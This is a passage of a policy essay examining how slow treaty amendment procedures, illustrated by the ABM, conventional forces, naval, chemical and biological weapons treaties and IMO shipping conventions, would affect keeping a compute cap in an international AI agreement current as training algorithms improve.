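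After two years, a cap of 10²⁵ allows what 9 × 10²⁵ would have allowed at the start. This loosening would be serious even if *a* were only 2. The drafters could compensate for the delay by setting the first cap nine times lower, at about 1.1 × 10²⁴, but that would restrict developers more than the drafters intended in the early months, and a legislature might not ratify a cap that low.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a is 3, this drift would let a developer match that model without exceeding the limit about 18 months after it was trained, because 3 to the power 1.5 is slightly more than 5.

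The eight-year figures extend the current trend and are not forecasts. Starting from tasks that take a person a working week, a 107-million-fold increase would reach tasks that take about two million years of full-time work. The trend would break long before that, or the measure would stop being meaningful. Even the two-year figure for task length is very uncertain. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time implies growth of between 23 and 113 times. The choice of starting year matters even more, since the 89-day doubling time would give almost 300 times.

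Assuming that a stays constant may also underestimate how fast the cap loosens. If algorithmic progress sped up 1.9 times, as Anthropic's benchmark scores did, a would rise from 3 to about 8, and the cap would loosen 65-fold in two years. But benchmark scores also improve when companies spend more on training, so the speedup in algorithmic progress could be smaller.

### An agreement that slows AI

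METR's trend in task length is a poor guide to how quickly a cap on training compute would become less effective if the parties obeyed it. The trend comes from years when companies were free to use both better algorithms and far more compute. Under the cap, training compute would stop growing at the limit and only the algorithms would improve, so task length would probably grow more slowly than the table shows.

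Growth in compute would still matter for a state outside the agreement. If its largest training runs grow by a factor of g each year, and algorithmic methods spread freely, its effective compute grows by a factor of (a × g)ᵀ over T years. If a is 3 and g is 4, the outsider's effective compute grows 144-fold in two years, while that of a member already training at the cap grows 9-fold. A two-year ratification procedure would delay an urgent increase in the cap as much as it would delay a reduction.

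The treaty could also slow algorithmic progress, through research restrictions like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If these cut the yearly factor a from 3 to 1.5, two years of waiting would loosen the cap by a factor of 2.25 rather than 9, which the parties could perhaps tolerate. Eight years would still loosen it 26-fold. Keeping the loosening below a factor of two would require holding a to at most 1.41 for a two-year procedure, or 1.09 for an eight-year one.

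Reaching such low values would be difficult, because a few researchers might secretly develop a new training method on a small number of machines. Existing models can also help with research, so a ban on training larger ones would not by itself end the acceleration METR described. Nor would a treaty slow AI development during its initial ratification. If negotiators fix the cap at signature and ratification takes two years, the cap may be nine times looser than they intended by the time the treaty takes effect.

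Slow amendment was less of a problem for earlier treaties partly because their subjects changed slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that the amount of nuclear material in peaceful use had risen by 70% since 1999. If that increase took 17 years, the amount grew by about 3% a year, or about 40% over the eleven years before the amendment took effect. The delay left a gap in legal protection, but the duty to guard a nuclear site was as useful in 2016 as it had been in 2005. Delay did much more harm to the Doha Amendment because its targets were tied to specific dates.

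An AI treaty would contain provisions of both kinds. A right to enter a data centre and examine its records works the same way whether the cap is 10²³ or 10²⁵, and so does a duty to report that developers have lost control of a model. Legislatures could ratify these provisions once and take years to change them later without much harm.

The conditions that trigger an inspection can still become outdated. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit looks safe. After two years of progress at a = 3, however, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about seven months. Inspectors would still have their right of entry, but the number of chips that triggers an inspection would need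 to fall.

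## Arms and technology treaties overtaken by technical change

Earlier arms treaties also contained numbers and definitions that later needed to change. The best-documented case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States and Russia spent much of the 1990s trying to update it, but by mid-2002 it was no longer in force.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 to avoid a race between missiles and defences against them. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to be sure that some got through. The treaty therefore banned any defence of a whole country and allowed each side two local sites, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. A protocol signed in July 1974 cut this to one site. It took nearly two years to enter into force, even though neither side had built a second site.

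### Lasers and the wording of 1972

Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) defines an ABM system by its purpose, countering strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and by a list of devices, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Article V bans developing, testing or deploying such systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. The negotiators knew that something like a laser might later replace the interceptor. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), the two sides agreed to discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles" and to adopt those limits by amendment.

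In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a missile defence based partly in space. Two years later his administration claimed that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed much more testing than previously assumed. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the United States could test technologies unknown in 1972 but not deploy them. Senator Sam Nunn studied what officials had told the Senate before ratification and concluded that the treaty banned testing them too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, the American and Soviet governments had followed this narrower reading for 15 years.

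The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* reports that Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, complained that the new, broad reading would gut the treaty. European allies also objected. Within weeks Secretary of State George Shultz promised to keep to the traditional, narrow reading, but insisted that the broad one was justified. The administration had little to gain from the dispute at that point, since the traditional reading was enough for the planned five-year, $26 billion research programme, according to an internal paper published by the U.S. State Department.

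The Senate responded in 1988, when it consented to a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. It attached a condition that the United States would interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate understood it at the time, unless the Senate or a new statute approved a change. A similar condition on an AI treaty would stop a president from redefining "training run" to exempt a favoured company. But it would also bind later officials to what their predecessors told senators about a technology that has since changed.

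### How fast is a strategic missile?

The next dispute concerned defences against shorter-range missiles. American interest in better "theatre" defences grew after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in the 1991 Gulf War. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences, but it banned giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles, which it did not define. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* explains why the missing definition had become a problem. In 1972 the two sides had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, so a defence against it could fall under the treaty's ban.

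Talks began in late 1993. The United States proposed to treat an interceptor as strategic only if it had shown in a test that it could hit a target moving faster than 5 kilometres a second; long-range missiles reach at least 7. Russia replied that an interceptor could have this ability without demonstrating it, and wanted to limit the speed of the interceptor itself to 3 kilometres a second. The two presidents settled the main points at Helsinki in March 1997, and their governments signed the agreements that September with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine.

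| | Interceptors up to 3 km a second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Targets allowed in tests | Up to 5 km a second, with a range of up to 3,500 km | The same |
| Who decides whether the system complies | Nobody needs to, if the tests stay within these limits | Each country decides for itself |
| Interceptors in space | Not covered, because the parties count them as faster | Banned |

Some arms control experts objected that an interceptor's performance declines gradually as targets get faster, so one that reliably hits targets moving at 5 kilometres a second will probably hit some moving at 7. An AI treaty that relied on tests of dangerous capabilities would have the same difficulty. Russia's objection would apply too, since a developer could keep a model officially below a capability threshold by never giving it the harder test.

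The talks took nearly four years. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a fixed compute cap will allow 81 times as much effective compute after four years. A replacement cap that took as long to negotiate would not yet have gone to any legislature for approval.

### When an update puts the whole treaty to a vote

The Clinton administration first said the talks would clarify the ABM Treaty, and that a clarification would not need the Senate's consent. It said the same about a memorandum naming Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as joint successors to the Soviet Union. Russia needed the memorandum because several Soviet radars and a test range were now in other countries. The memorandum did not change the treaty's limits on defences.

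Many in Congress disagreed. In 1997 the Senate consented to an urgent change to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, but only on condition that the president first certify that he would submit the succession memorandum. The administration lacked the votes to remove the condition and gave in. It had already agreed in March to submit the agreements on theatre defences.

Some senators wanted to protect their role in making treaties. But according to the Congressional Research Service, others wanted a debate on the memorandum, which concerned the location of old radars, so that they could reopen the whole ABM Treaty. Some opponents argued that the treaty had ended with the Soviet Union, and defeating the memorandum might have helped them get rid of the treaty altogether.

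President Clinton said he would submit the 1997 agreements to the Senate after Russia's parliament, the Duma, approved START II, a treaty signed in 1993 to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The Duma did not approve START II until April 2000, and Clinton still did not submit the agreements. The Arms Control Association records that efforts to bring them into force ended in 2002. The Senate never voted on them, and they never entered into force.

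Meanwhile, in March 1999, the Senate voted 97 to 3 to make a nationwide missile defence national policy. Such a defence conflicted with the ABM Treaty, and no agreement on theatre defences could resolve that conflict. The administration planned to begin with 100 interceptors in Alaska, mainly to stop missiles from North Korea. In January 2000 it gave Russia a draft protocol that would have allowed this deployment.

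According to Strobe Talbott, who led the American side in the talks, Russian generals doubted that the United States would stop at 100 interceptors, because it could quickly add more once it had the radars and satellites (*Unfinished Business*, Arms Control Association). They had reason to worry, since the draft let either side request further negotiations from March 2001 and Washington already planned to expand to 250 interceptors (Boese 2000, *Leaked Documents Detail U.S. ABM Strategy*). Russian officials told Talbott's team that the only way to preserve the treaty was to leave every word and punctuation mark unchanged.

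Russia had another reason to wait. The Senate would probably reject a modified ABM Treaty, so a painful concession would gain Russia little. In April 2000, 25 Republican senators wrote to Clinton that a deal limiting the defence to one site had little hope of approval. They were nine short of the 34 needed to block a treaty, but they included the majority leader and Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Helms said that a modified treaty would be "dead-on-arrival" and that the outgoing administration's commitments would not bind the next one.

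### Did the failed update end the ABM Treaty?

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. The treaty required a withdrawing party to state the "extraordinary events" that had endangered its supreme interests. The US note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. The United States left six months after giving notice, and Russia abandoned START II. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* reports that work on the missile defense site in Alaska began within days of the US departure.

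The 1997 agreements could not have prevented this by themselves, because they concerned theatre defences and Bush wanted to defend the whole country. The draft protocol of 2000 might have done more, since it would have permitted the Alaskan site. By the end of 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the draft would have allowed. But it had also developed ship-based defences, which the draft would still have banned.

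Many opponents of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty wanted to end it rather than repair it. Speakers at the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* celebrated a campaign to overturn it that began in 1995 or earlier. Bush had promised during the election to discard it. In 2000, the Senate's Republican leaders would have rejected any text acceptable to Russia as too strict, and would have accepted only one that limited almost nothing.

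An earlier attempt to revise the ABM Treaty might have had a better chance. In his address of 5 October 1991 announcing nuclear cuts, Gorbachev said that he was ready to discuss an American proposal for non-nuclear missile defences. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the Soviet government had never before agreed to discuss a system that would violate the treaty. After the Soviet Union collapsed that December, American and Russian officials continued the discussion in 1992, but the Clinton administration did not pursue it. Talbott thought that the Russians had taken part largely as a favour to the first President Bush, so the opportunity may have been small.

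The 2000 election probably mattered more than the missing amendment. Talbott writes that the Russians expected either a quick deal or a delay in construction from Al Gore, who lost Florida by 537 votes and with it the presidency. If Gore had won, the treaty would probably have survived for some years, perhaps with an exception for Alaska. The failure to update the treaty gave a president who already disliked it a strong argument for leaving, though it did not force the United States out.

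An exit veto like the one in the NATO law might have stopped Bush from withdrawing from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, because Democrats controlled the Senate by one seat. The veto would have kept the treaty in force, but Congress would still have been bound by its own policy of building a national missile defence, which conflicted with the treaty.

### Tanks, alliances and an unratified repair

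The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the Senate used as leverage in 1997, had its own problem with updates. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it in November 1990. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, for example, with lower limits in particular regions. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the following July, before the treaty entered into force. When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted towards the eastern group's limits.

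Technology played little part in this. Inspectors could count tanks as easily in 1999 as in 1990, but the two groups to which the limits applied no longer existed as military rivals. In November 1999 the parties signed an adapted treaty, which replaced the group limits with limits for each country and each territory. All 30 parties had to ratify it.

Russia ratified the adapted treaty in 2004. The NATO states refused to do so until Russia withdrew its remaining forces from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised at the summit where they signed the treaty. They had a fair reason to insist, since limits on foreign troops mean little if a state ignores its promises to remove them. But because Russia wanted the new text, their refusal made updating the treaty a way to pressure Russia in another dispute.

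The leverage failed, and Russia suspended its participation in December 2007, citing among other things NATO's failure to ratify, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Four years later the United States and its allies stopped sharing the treaty's data with Russia. Russia completed its formal withdrawal in November 2023, nearly two years into its full-scale war in Ukraine, and the NATO parties then suspended the treaty. The treaty had achieved much of its purpose early, when the parties destroyed more than 50,000 weapons. Delay in updating it did less harm than a similar delay would under a compute cap, because the weapons already destroyed stayed destroyed.

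### Warships built to the limit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer parallel to a compute cap. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy wanted to stop an expensive race to build battleships. They capped each country's total tonnage, allowing Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

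The treaty was less strict about cruisers, which are smaller and faster. They could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns wider than 8 inches, but a country could build any number of them. Navies soon built cruisers up to both limits, and the race shifted to these ships. A conference in Geneva failed to stop it in 1927, and the powers did not cap their cruisers until they met in London in 1930.

Designers then worked around the new rules. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers carried 6.1-inch guns, which put them in the category for cruisers with lighter guns, but they were built to take 8-inch guns later. Japan installed the larger guns in 1939, after the treaties had ended. AI developers under a compute cap would have the same incentive. They could train a model just below the limit and prepare methods to improve it afterwards, particularly if the treaty counted only the main training run.

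Another weakness of the Washington treaty was that it capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers, which did not account for improvements in their aircraft. The treaty also let countries convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into carriers instead of scrapping them, and the United States and Japan each converted two. While the treaty largely stopped battleship construction, navies learned to use carriers, and aircraft gained range and carried heavier bombs. A 27,000-ton carrier was therefore far more dangerous in 1941 than in 1922. The treaty did not cause this by itself, since better aircraft would have made carriers important anyway.

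The drafters had expected some of this and required a conference after eight years to consider technical developments. That timing contributed to the London agreement. But they did not solve the political problem of Japan's resentment at its lower ratio, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Under the exit clause, one country's notice ended the treaty for all five after two years.

In 1936, the United States, Britain and France signed a replacement naval treaty that could be changed faster. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan or Italy failed to accept it by April 1937. In 1938, after reports that Japan was building larger ships, the three governments used another clause to raise the tonnage limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. This took just three months, but it only helped them match a rival outside the treaty.

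### Banning a purpose instead of a device

In *Jurisprudential space junk*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compares treaties overtaken by technology to debris in orbit, such as dead satellites that stay up and get in the way. The 1907 Hague Declaration on dropping explosives from balloons fits this description. It was to last until a third peace conference, which never met, so it formally still binds a few states, long after bombers replaced balloons.

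Treaties can be "overtaken" in different ways that need different repairs. States can ignore the balloon declaration because hardly anyone now wants to do what it describes. The cruiser race required a new limit because navies had shifted their effort to ships that the old limit barely restrained. The ABM Treaty still restrained its parties, which was why its American opponents wanted to get rid of it. One clause of a treaty can also become outdated while the rest remains useful, so the parties should be able to replace that clause without risking the whole agreement.

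Some drafters have avoided lists of devices. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans equipment designed to use them in war. The ban therefore covers a germ made for an attack with today's gene-editing tools, which did not exist in 1972. The parties have not had to amend this definition in more than fifty years.

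The wording of the Biological Weapons Convention has lasted better than compliance with it. The Soviet Union, which had helped to create the convention, ran an enormous secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Even with inspectors, the purpose test would be hard to apply, because a laboratory can study the same germ for a vaccine or a weapon. A broad ban is easier to keep current partly because it leaves the hardest question, whether someone has broken it, to be argued later.

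An AI treaty could ban the development of superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Improvements in algorithms would not make that wording obsolete, but governments could argue about whether a model met the definition until after it had been built. A government that wanted to continue development could point to one task at which people were still better. The wording of the ABM Treaty was less ambiguous, and it still led to a dispute over lasers.

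The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and separately lists particular chemicals that states must declare and inspectors must check. The nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 was therefore illegal as a weapon even before the parties added its family to the lists. An AI treaty could ban certain dangerous systems outright and use the compute threshold only to decide which training runs inspectors examine. An outdated threshold would then let some banned systems escape inspection, but they would still be illegal. This arrangement requires a definition of the banned systems that inspectors can apply, and such a definition is harder to write for general intelligence than for a nerve agent.

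### What carries over to a compute cap

The missile and tank treaties used units whose meaning did not change. A target moving at 5 kilometres a second was as hard to hit in 2001 as in 1997, and a limit of 20,000 tanks still restricted the same thing. The meaning of a FLOP limit changes as algorithms improve, because the same amount of computation can then train a more capable model. Limits on carrier tonnage partly had this problem, and so did American export thresholds for supercomputers, which officials had to keep raising as ordinary computers became faster.

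The ABM Treaty became too strict for one party, which complained, tried to amend it and left, whereas a compute cap normally becomes too loose. The companies a cap restrains have no reason to complain about that, and a government can keep its reputation for compliance while its developers build models that the cap was meant to prevent. Waiting for a party to demand an amendment would therefore be a poor way to find out that the cap needs one. A fixed review date, like the naval treaty's, would help, but its eight-year wait would be far too long. The ABM Treaty provided for a review every five years, and the Federation of American Scientists was still arguing in 1987 that it needed periodic updating.

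The ABM and conventional forces cases both show how governments can hold up an amendment over another issue. Clinton tied the 1997 agreements to START II, and NATO governments tied the adapted treaty to the withdrawal of Russian troops from Georgia and Moldova. If a lower compute cap needed fresh consent from Washington and Beijing, either could demand concessions on chip exports or Taiwan in return. The party less worried about AI would have more leverage, because the old cap would become looser the longer they bargained.

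One way around this may be for legislators to approve a change in advance, provided it meets standards they have set. The Office of Legal Counsel had said that both houses of Congress could do this by majority vote. Congress had written the figures of 5 kilometres a second and 3,500 kilometres into a defence act for 1996, and for a time the Clinton administration was prepared to claim that this amounted to approving the agreement on slower interceptors before negotiators finished it. Members of Congress objected that the figures were only part of the deal, and the administration abandoned the claim.

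Their objection suggests that an advance authorisation for AI would need to cover more than the compute cap. When legislatures approve the treaty, they could also authorise executives to accept any later cap below a stated ceiling. They should do the same for the terms that would have to change with it, such as how many chips a site may hold before inspectors can enter and whether later tuning counts towards the compute total. Otherwise, a change in the chip threshold could still send the whole package back to the Senate.

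## Amendments that take effect unless states object

Even if legislatures authorised their governments in advance to accept a lower compute cap, each government would still have to send in its acceptance, and some might take years to do so. Shipping regulators had this problem in the 1960s and solved it by treating each government as having accepted an amendment unless it objected.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, oversees the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). Governments adopted six amendments to the 1960 version between 1966 and 1973, and each needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. None of them got it, according to IMO's *Conventions*. The convention itself had needed only fifteen acceptances to enter into force, but the number an amendment needed rose as more states joined. In 1974 the governments instead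 wrote all the stalled changes into a new convention, which entered into force in 1980, fourteen years after they had adopted the first of the changes.

The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance for most of its technical annex. Under this procedure, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless enough states object first.

### From the vote to the fixed date

A government sends its proposal to IMO, which circulates it at least six months before a committee open to all the parties considers it. The committee adopts the amendment by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present. Parties then have two years to object, unless the committee chooses a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of world tonnage.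 Otherwise it counts as accepted when the period ends and enters into force six months later. i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* shows that changes to the convention's articles and to the first chapter of the annex still need explicit acceptance.

MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, has a similar procedure with a shorter minimum. Its Article 16, which appears in acts.co.za's *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986* (1986), allows an objection period of ten months, again followed by six months before entry into force. The 16-month figure for tacit amendments comes from adding these two periods, though IMO gives 18 to 24 months as the general range.

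A recent example is the plan to make the north-east Atlantic a zone with stricter limits on ships' exhaust. IMO's secretariat circulated the draft on 24 October 2025, and the committee adopted it at a meeting that ended on 1 May 2026. According to IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on Its Eighty-Fourth Session* (2026), it will count as accepted on 1 March 2027 and enter into force on 1 September 2027 unless enough states object. The formal steps therefore take about 22 months. Sometimes no state objects, as with a 2005 change to MARPOL, according to University of Oregon's *Amendments to the Appendix to Annex V to the International Convention*.

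Tacit acceptance can change the result even if no government changes its mind. Suppose a treaty has thirty parties, of which twelve accept an amendment, three object and fifteen do nothing. If the amendment needs explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, it fails because it is eight short of the required twenty. If it takes effect unless a third of the parties object, it passes because blocking it would take ten objections and there are only three.

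A single state can usually escape a shipping amendment by objecting to it. Under SOLAS, however, other parties then do not have to recognise the safety certificates of that state's ships on the matters the amendment covers, and inspectors may hold a ship in port if its papers are not in order. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, and the other parties must still recognise its certificates. MARPOL also lets a party declare that an amendment to an annex will not bind it without its express approval. The United States did this for the 1992 rules on double-hulled tankers because Congress had already passed its own.

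### Variants in other treaties

Several treaties outside shipping also let changes take effect without ratification, but they differ on whether a state can opt out of a change it opposes.

| Procedure | Who votes | Deadline for objecting | Can one state escape? | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS, most of the annex | Two-thirds of parties voting | Two years, or at least one if the committee so decides | Yes | 18 to 24 months |
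| MARPOL annexes | Two-thirds of parties voting | At least 10 months | Yes | At least 16 months |
| Montreal Protocol adjustments | All parties by consensus, or two-thirds including a majority of both developed and developing countries | None | No, except by leaving the protocol | About 8 months in 2007 |
| Technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention | The Executive Council recommends; all parties decide if anyone objects | 90 days | No | About a year from the proposal if nobody objects; 20 months for Novichok agents |
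| International Health Regulations | World Health Assembly | 10 months from official notice | Yes | 12 months from official notice |
| Whaling convention | Three-quarters of votes cast | 90 days, and at least 90 more if anyone objects | Yes | 3 months, or at least 6 after an objection |

The Montreal Protocol, made under an earlier framework convention on the ozone layer, gives its parties the strongest power in the table. They can tighten the phase-out schedule for a chemical the protocol already controls, and the new schedule binds all of them, including any that voted against it. In September 2007 they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, and the change took effect in May 2008. This power does not cover new chemicals, so the Kigali Amendment needed ratification.

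Developing countries could accept binding adjustments partly because a fund pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The parties created that fund through a 1990 amendment, which states ratified in the ordinary way. They could later change the schedules without reopening the question of who would pay. The separate majorities also prevent rich or poor countries from outvoting the other group.

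The Chemical Weapons Convention allows silent approval but no opt-outs. Its 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to recommend a technical change. If no party objects in the following 90 days, the change binds all parties 180 days after official notice. If a party objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails.

In October 2018, seven months after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to the convention's most strictly controlled list. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed its own list. The Council backed the three countries' proposal in January 2019, but Russia objected. That November the conference approved both proposals by consensus, after Russia dropped a disputed group of chemicals from its list. The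 changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

It is encouraging that governments so hostile to each other could agree to control Novichok agents. But they gave up almost nothing by doing so, because no country had a legitimate industry making them. Russia also got some chemicals of its own choosing onto the list. A lower compute cap, by contrast, would stop companies from doing something they openly want to do.

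The International Health Regulations, which require states to report and respond to dangerous outbreaks, let any state reject an amendment. In 2022 the World Health Assembly cut the time for doing so from eighteen months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the cut and kept the longer deadline. In June 2024 the assembly agreed by consensus on a larger set of amendments, including a new level of alert called a pandemic emergency. The United States had helped to start that revision under President Biden. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the Trump administration rejected the amendments as a threat to American sovereignty. They took effect for most other countries that September.

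The US rejection inconvenienced the other members but did not undo their own improvements, because a country that reports outbreaks promptly helps itself and its neighbours whether or not the United States does the same. Restraint on AI training depends much more on what rivals do. If either the United States or China opted out of a lower cap, the other would probably not keep to it.

Whaling shows what can happen when a majority uses an opt-out procedure to ban an industry. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to halt commercial whaling. Many of the states in favour had no whaling industry to lose. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Japan later withdrew its objection under American pressure, but it left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Norway still hunts whales commercially, which is lawful because it kept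 its objection. The halt nonetheless reduced whaling enormously, so a rule can still do good when some states opt out. Opt-outs would do more damage to a compute cap, because one oversized training run could defeat its purpose, whereas each whale that one country spares is a gain whatever other countries do.

### The dispute over shipping emissions

Tacit acceptance worked for MARPOL for about half a century before it became the focus of a political dispute. In April 2025 IMO's environment committee voted 63 to 16, with 24 abstentions, to approve a draft Net-Zero Framework that would amend MARPOL's Annex VI on air pollution. IMO (2025) describes the framework's two main elements as a global fuel standard and a price on greenhouse gas emissions. Ships that missed their targets would buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund whose uses would include helping developing countries.

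The April vote only allowed the text to circulate. The committee planned to adopt it at a special session in October, so that it would enter into force by tacit acceptance in 2027, before the first monitoring year began in January 2028. Of the countries that had voted for or against, four-fifths were in favour, well over the two-thirds that adoption required. But the United States had not attended. The shipowners' association BIMCO later recalled in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that even then it had found the support "less than impressive".

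The United States campaigned against the framework over the summer and threatened its supporters with visa restrictions and port fees. At the October session, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. MARPOL lets the committee choose the acceptance procedure each time it amends an annex. LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that the drafting group left both options in the text. Bureau Veritas, which inspects and certifies ships, thought the question "crystallised the divide" among delegates.

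If countries had acted as they voted in April, the framework would have entered into force under tacit acceptance but not under explicit acceptance. Annex VI had 108 parties. Explicit acceptance would have required 72 of them, with at least half of world tonnage, to accept. The 63 countries that voted for the framework would have been nine short, even if all had been parties and had ratified it. Under tacit acceptance, blocking it would have required objections from 36 parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage. The 16 countries that voted against it were twenty short of the first threshold.

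Explicit acceptance also suited opponents because a hesitant government could vote for the framework, avoid a quarrel with its supporters and then never ratify it. The Ammonia Energy Association's *IMO*, from an industry group that wants ships to use ammonia as fuel, says explicit acceptance rarely succeeds at the IMO. Switching to it would also have upset the framework's timetable. BIMCO explained that the drafters had set fixed dates on the assumption that the rules would take effect after 16 months. If ratification had taken longer, some duties might have been due before the rules were in force.

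Tacit acceptance did not guarantee that the framework would take effect, either. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where owners from many countries register their ships, together have more than 40% of world tonnage, so they could have come close to blocking the framework after its adoption. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* reports that supporters had begun to doubt that they could win with enough authority.

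The committee never voted on the acceptance procedure. On 17 October, when a vote seemed close, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 to 49, and Pacific island delegates walked out in protest, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. Opponents needed only a simple majority to stop a measure that needed two-thirds to pass. The 49 votes against adjournment were 46% of the 106 cast, so if they are a fair guide to firm support, the framework would have failed anyway. But some governments that voted for delay may have wanted to improve the text rather than abandon it.

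The delay also affected the north-east Atlantic zone and some minor rules on engines and data, which hardly anyone opposed. The drafters had put them in the same package, and BIMCO called them the "hostage" amendments. The committee had to take them out and adopt them separately the following spring. A treaty body that combines a routine update with a contested one can easily lose both.

At the spring 2026 meeting, the United States repeated that any emissions rule should need explicit acceptance, while several delegations defended tacit acceptance as IMO's long-standing practice. The United Arab Emirates, which opposed the framework, argued that a fund needed its own treaty, as the existing funds that compensate oil spill victims have. The Cook Islands supported the framework but also wanted a separate treaty for the fund. IMO's lawyers had earlier advised that MARPOL's parties could include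 the economic measures in that treaty if they chose.

A working group met in November and failed to agree on a text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) quotes researchers at University College London as saying that most of the states that spoke still backed the framework's design. But several delegations now argued that no scheme of mandatory payments belonged in Annex VI. IMO had planned to resume the special session on 4 December. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that when the committee's ordinary meeting opened on 30 November, IMO extended it to fill 4 December, so there could be no vote.

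On 4 December 2026 the member states postponed adoption for the second time and agreed on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under this outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline would also weaken the rules by starting with one set of targets instead of two and letting companies invest in clean shipping projects rather than pay into the fund.

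IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote by saying that a divided membership would find it harder to write the guidelines and set up the certification that the rules would need. The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) counters that every year shipowners order vessels that will burn fossil fuels for decades. Both are probably right, since a rule would achieve little if important flag states refused to enforce it, and many of the ships will already have been ordered if consensus takes another three years.

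Tacit acceptance makes it easier to bring an amendment into force only after the vote to adopt it. It may make the vote itself harder to win, because a government that knows its silence will bind it has to fight the amendment before adoption rather than quietly fail to ratify it afterwards.

### Which AI terms could change by silence?

Expensive rules can pass this way. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to bring a new security code for ships and ports into force within nineteen months of adopting it. They also used it for a sulphur limit that raised fuel bills across the industry from 2020. In each case most governments agreed on the danger, and each shipowner paid for its own compliance. By contrast, the Net-Zero Framework would have collected money from some ships and paid it out to others, and governments disagreed about whether it should exist at all.

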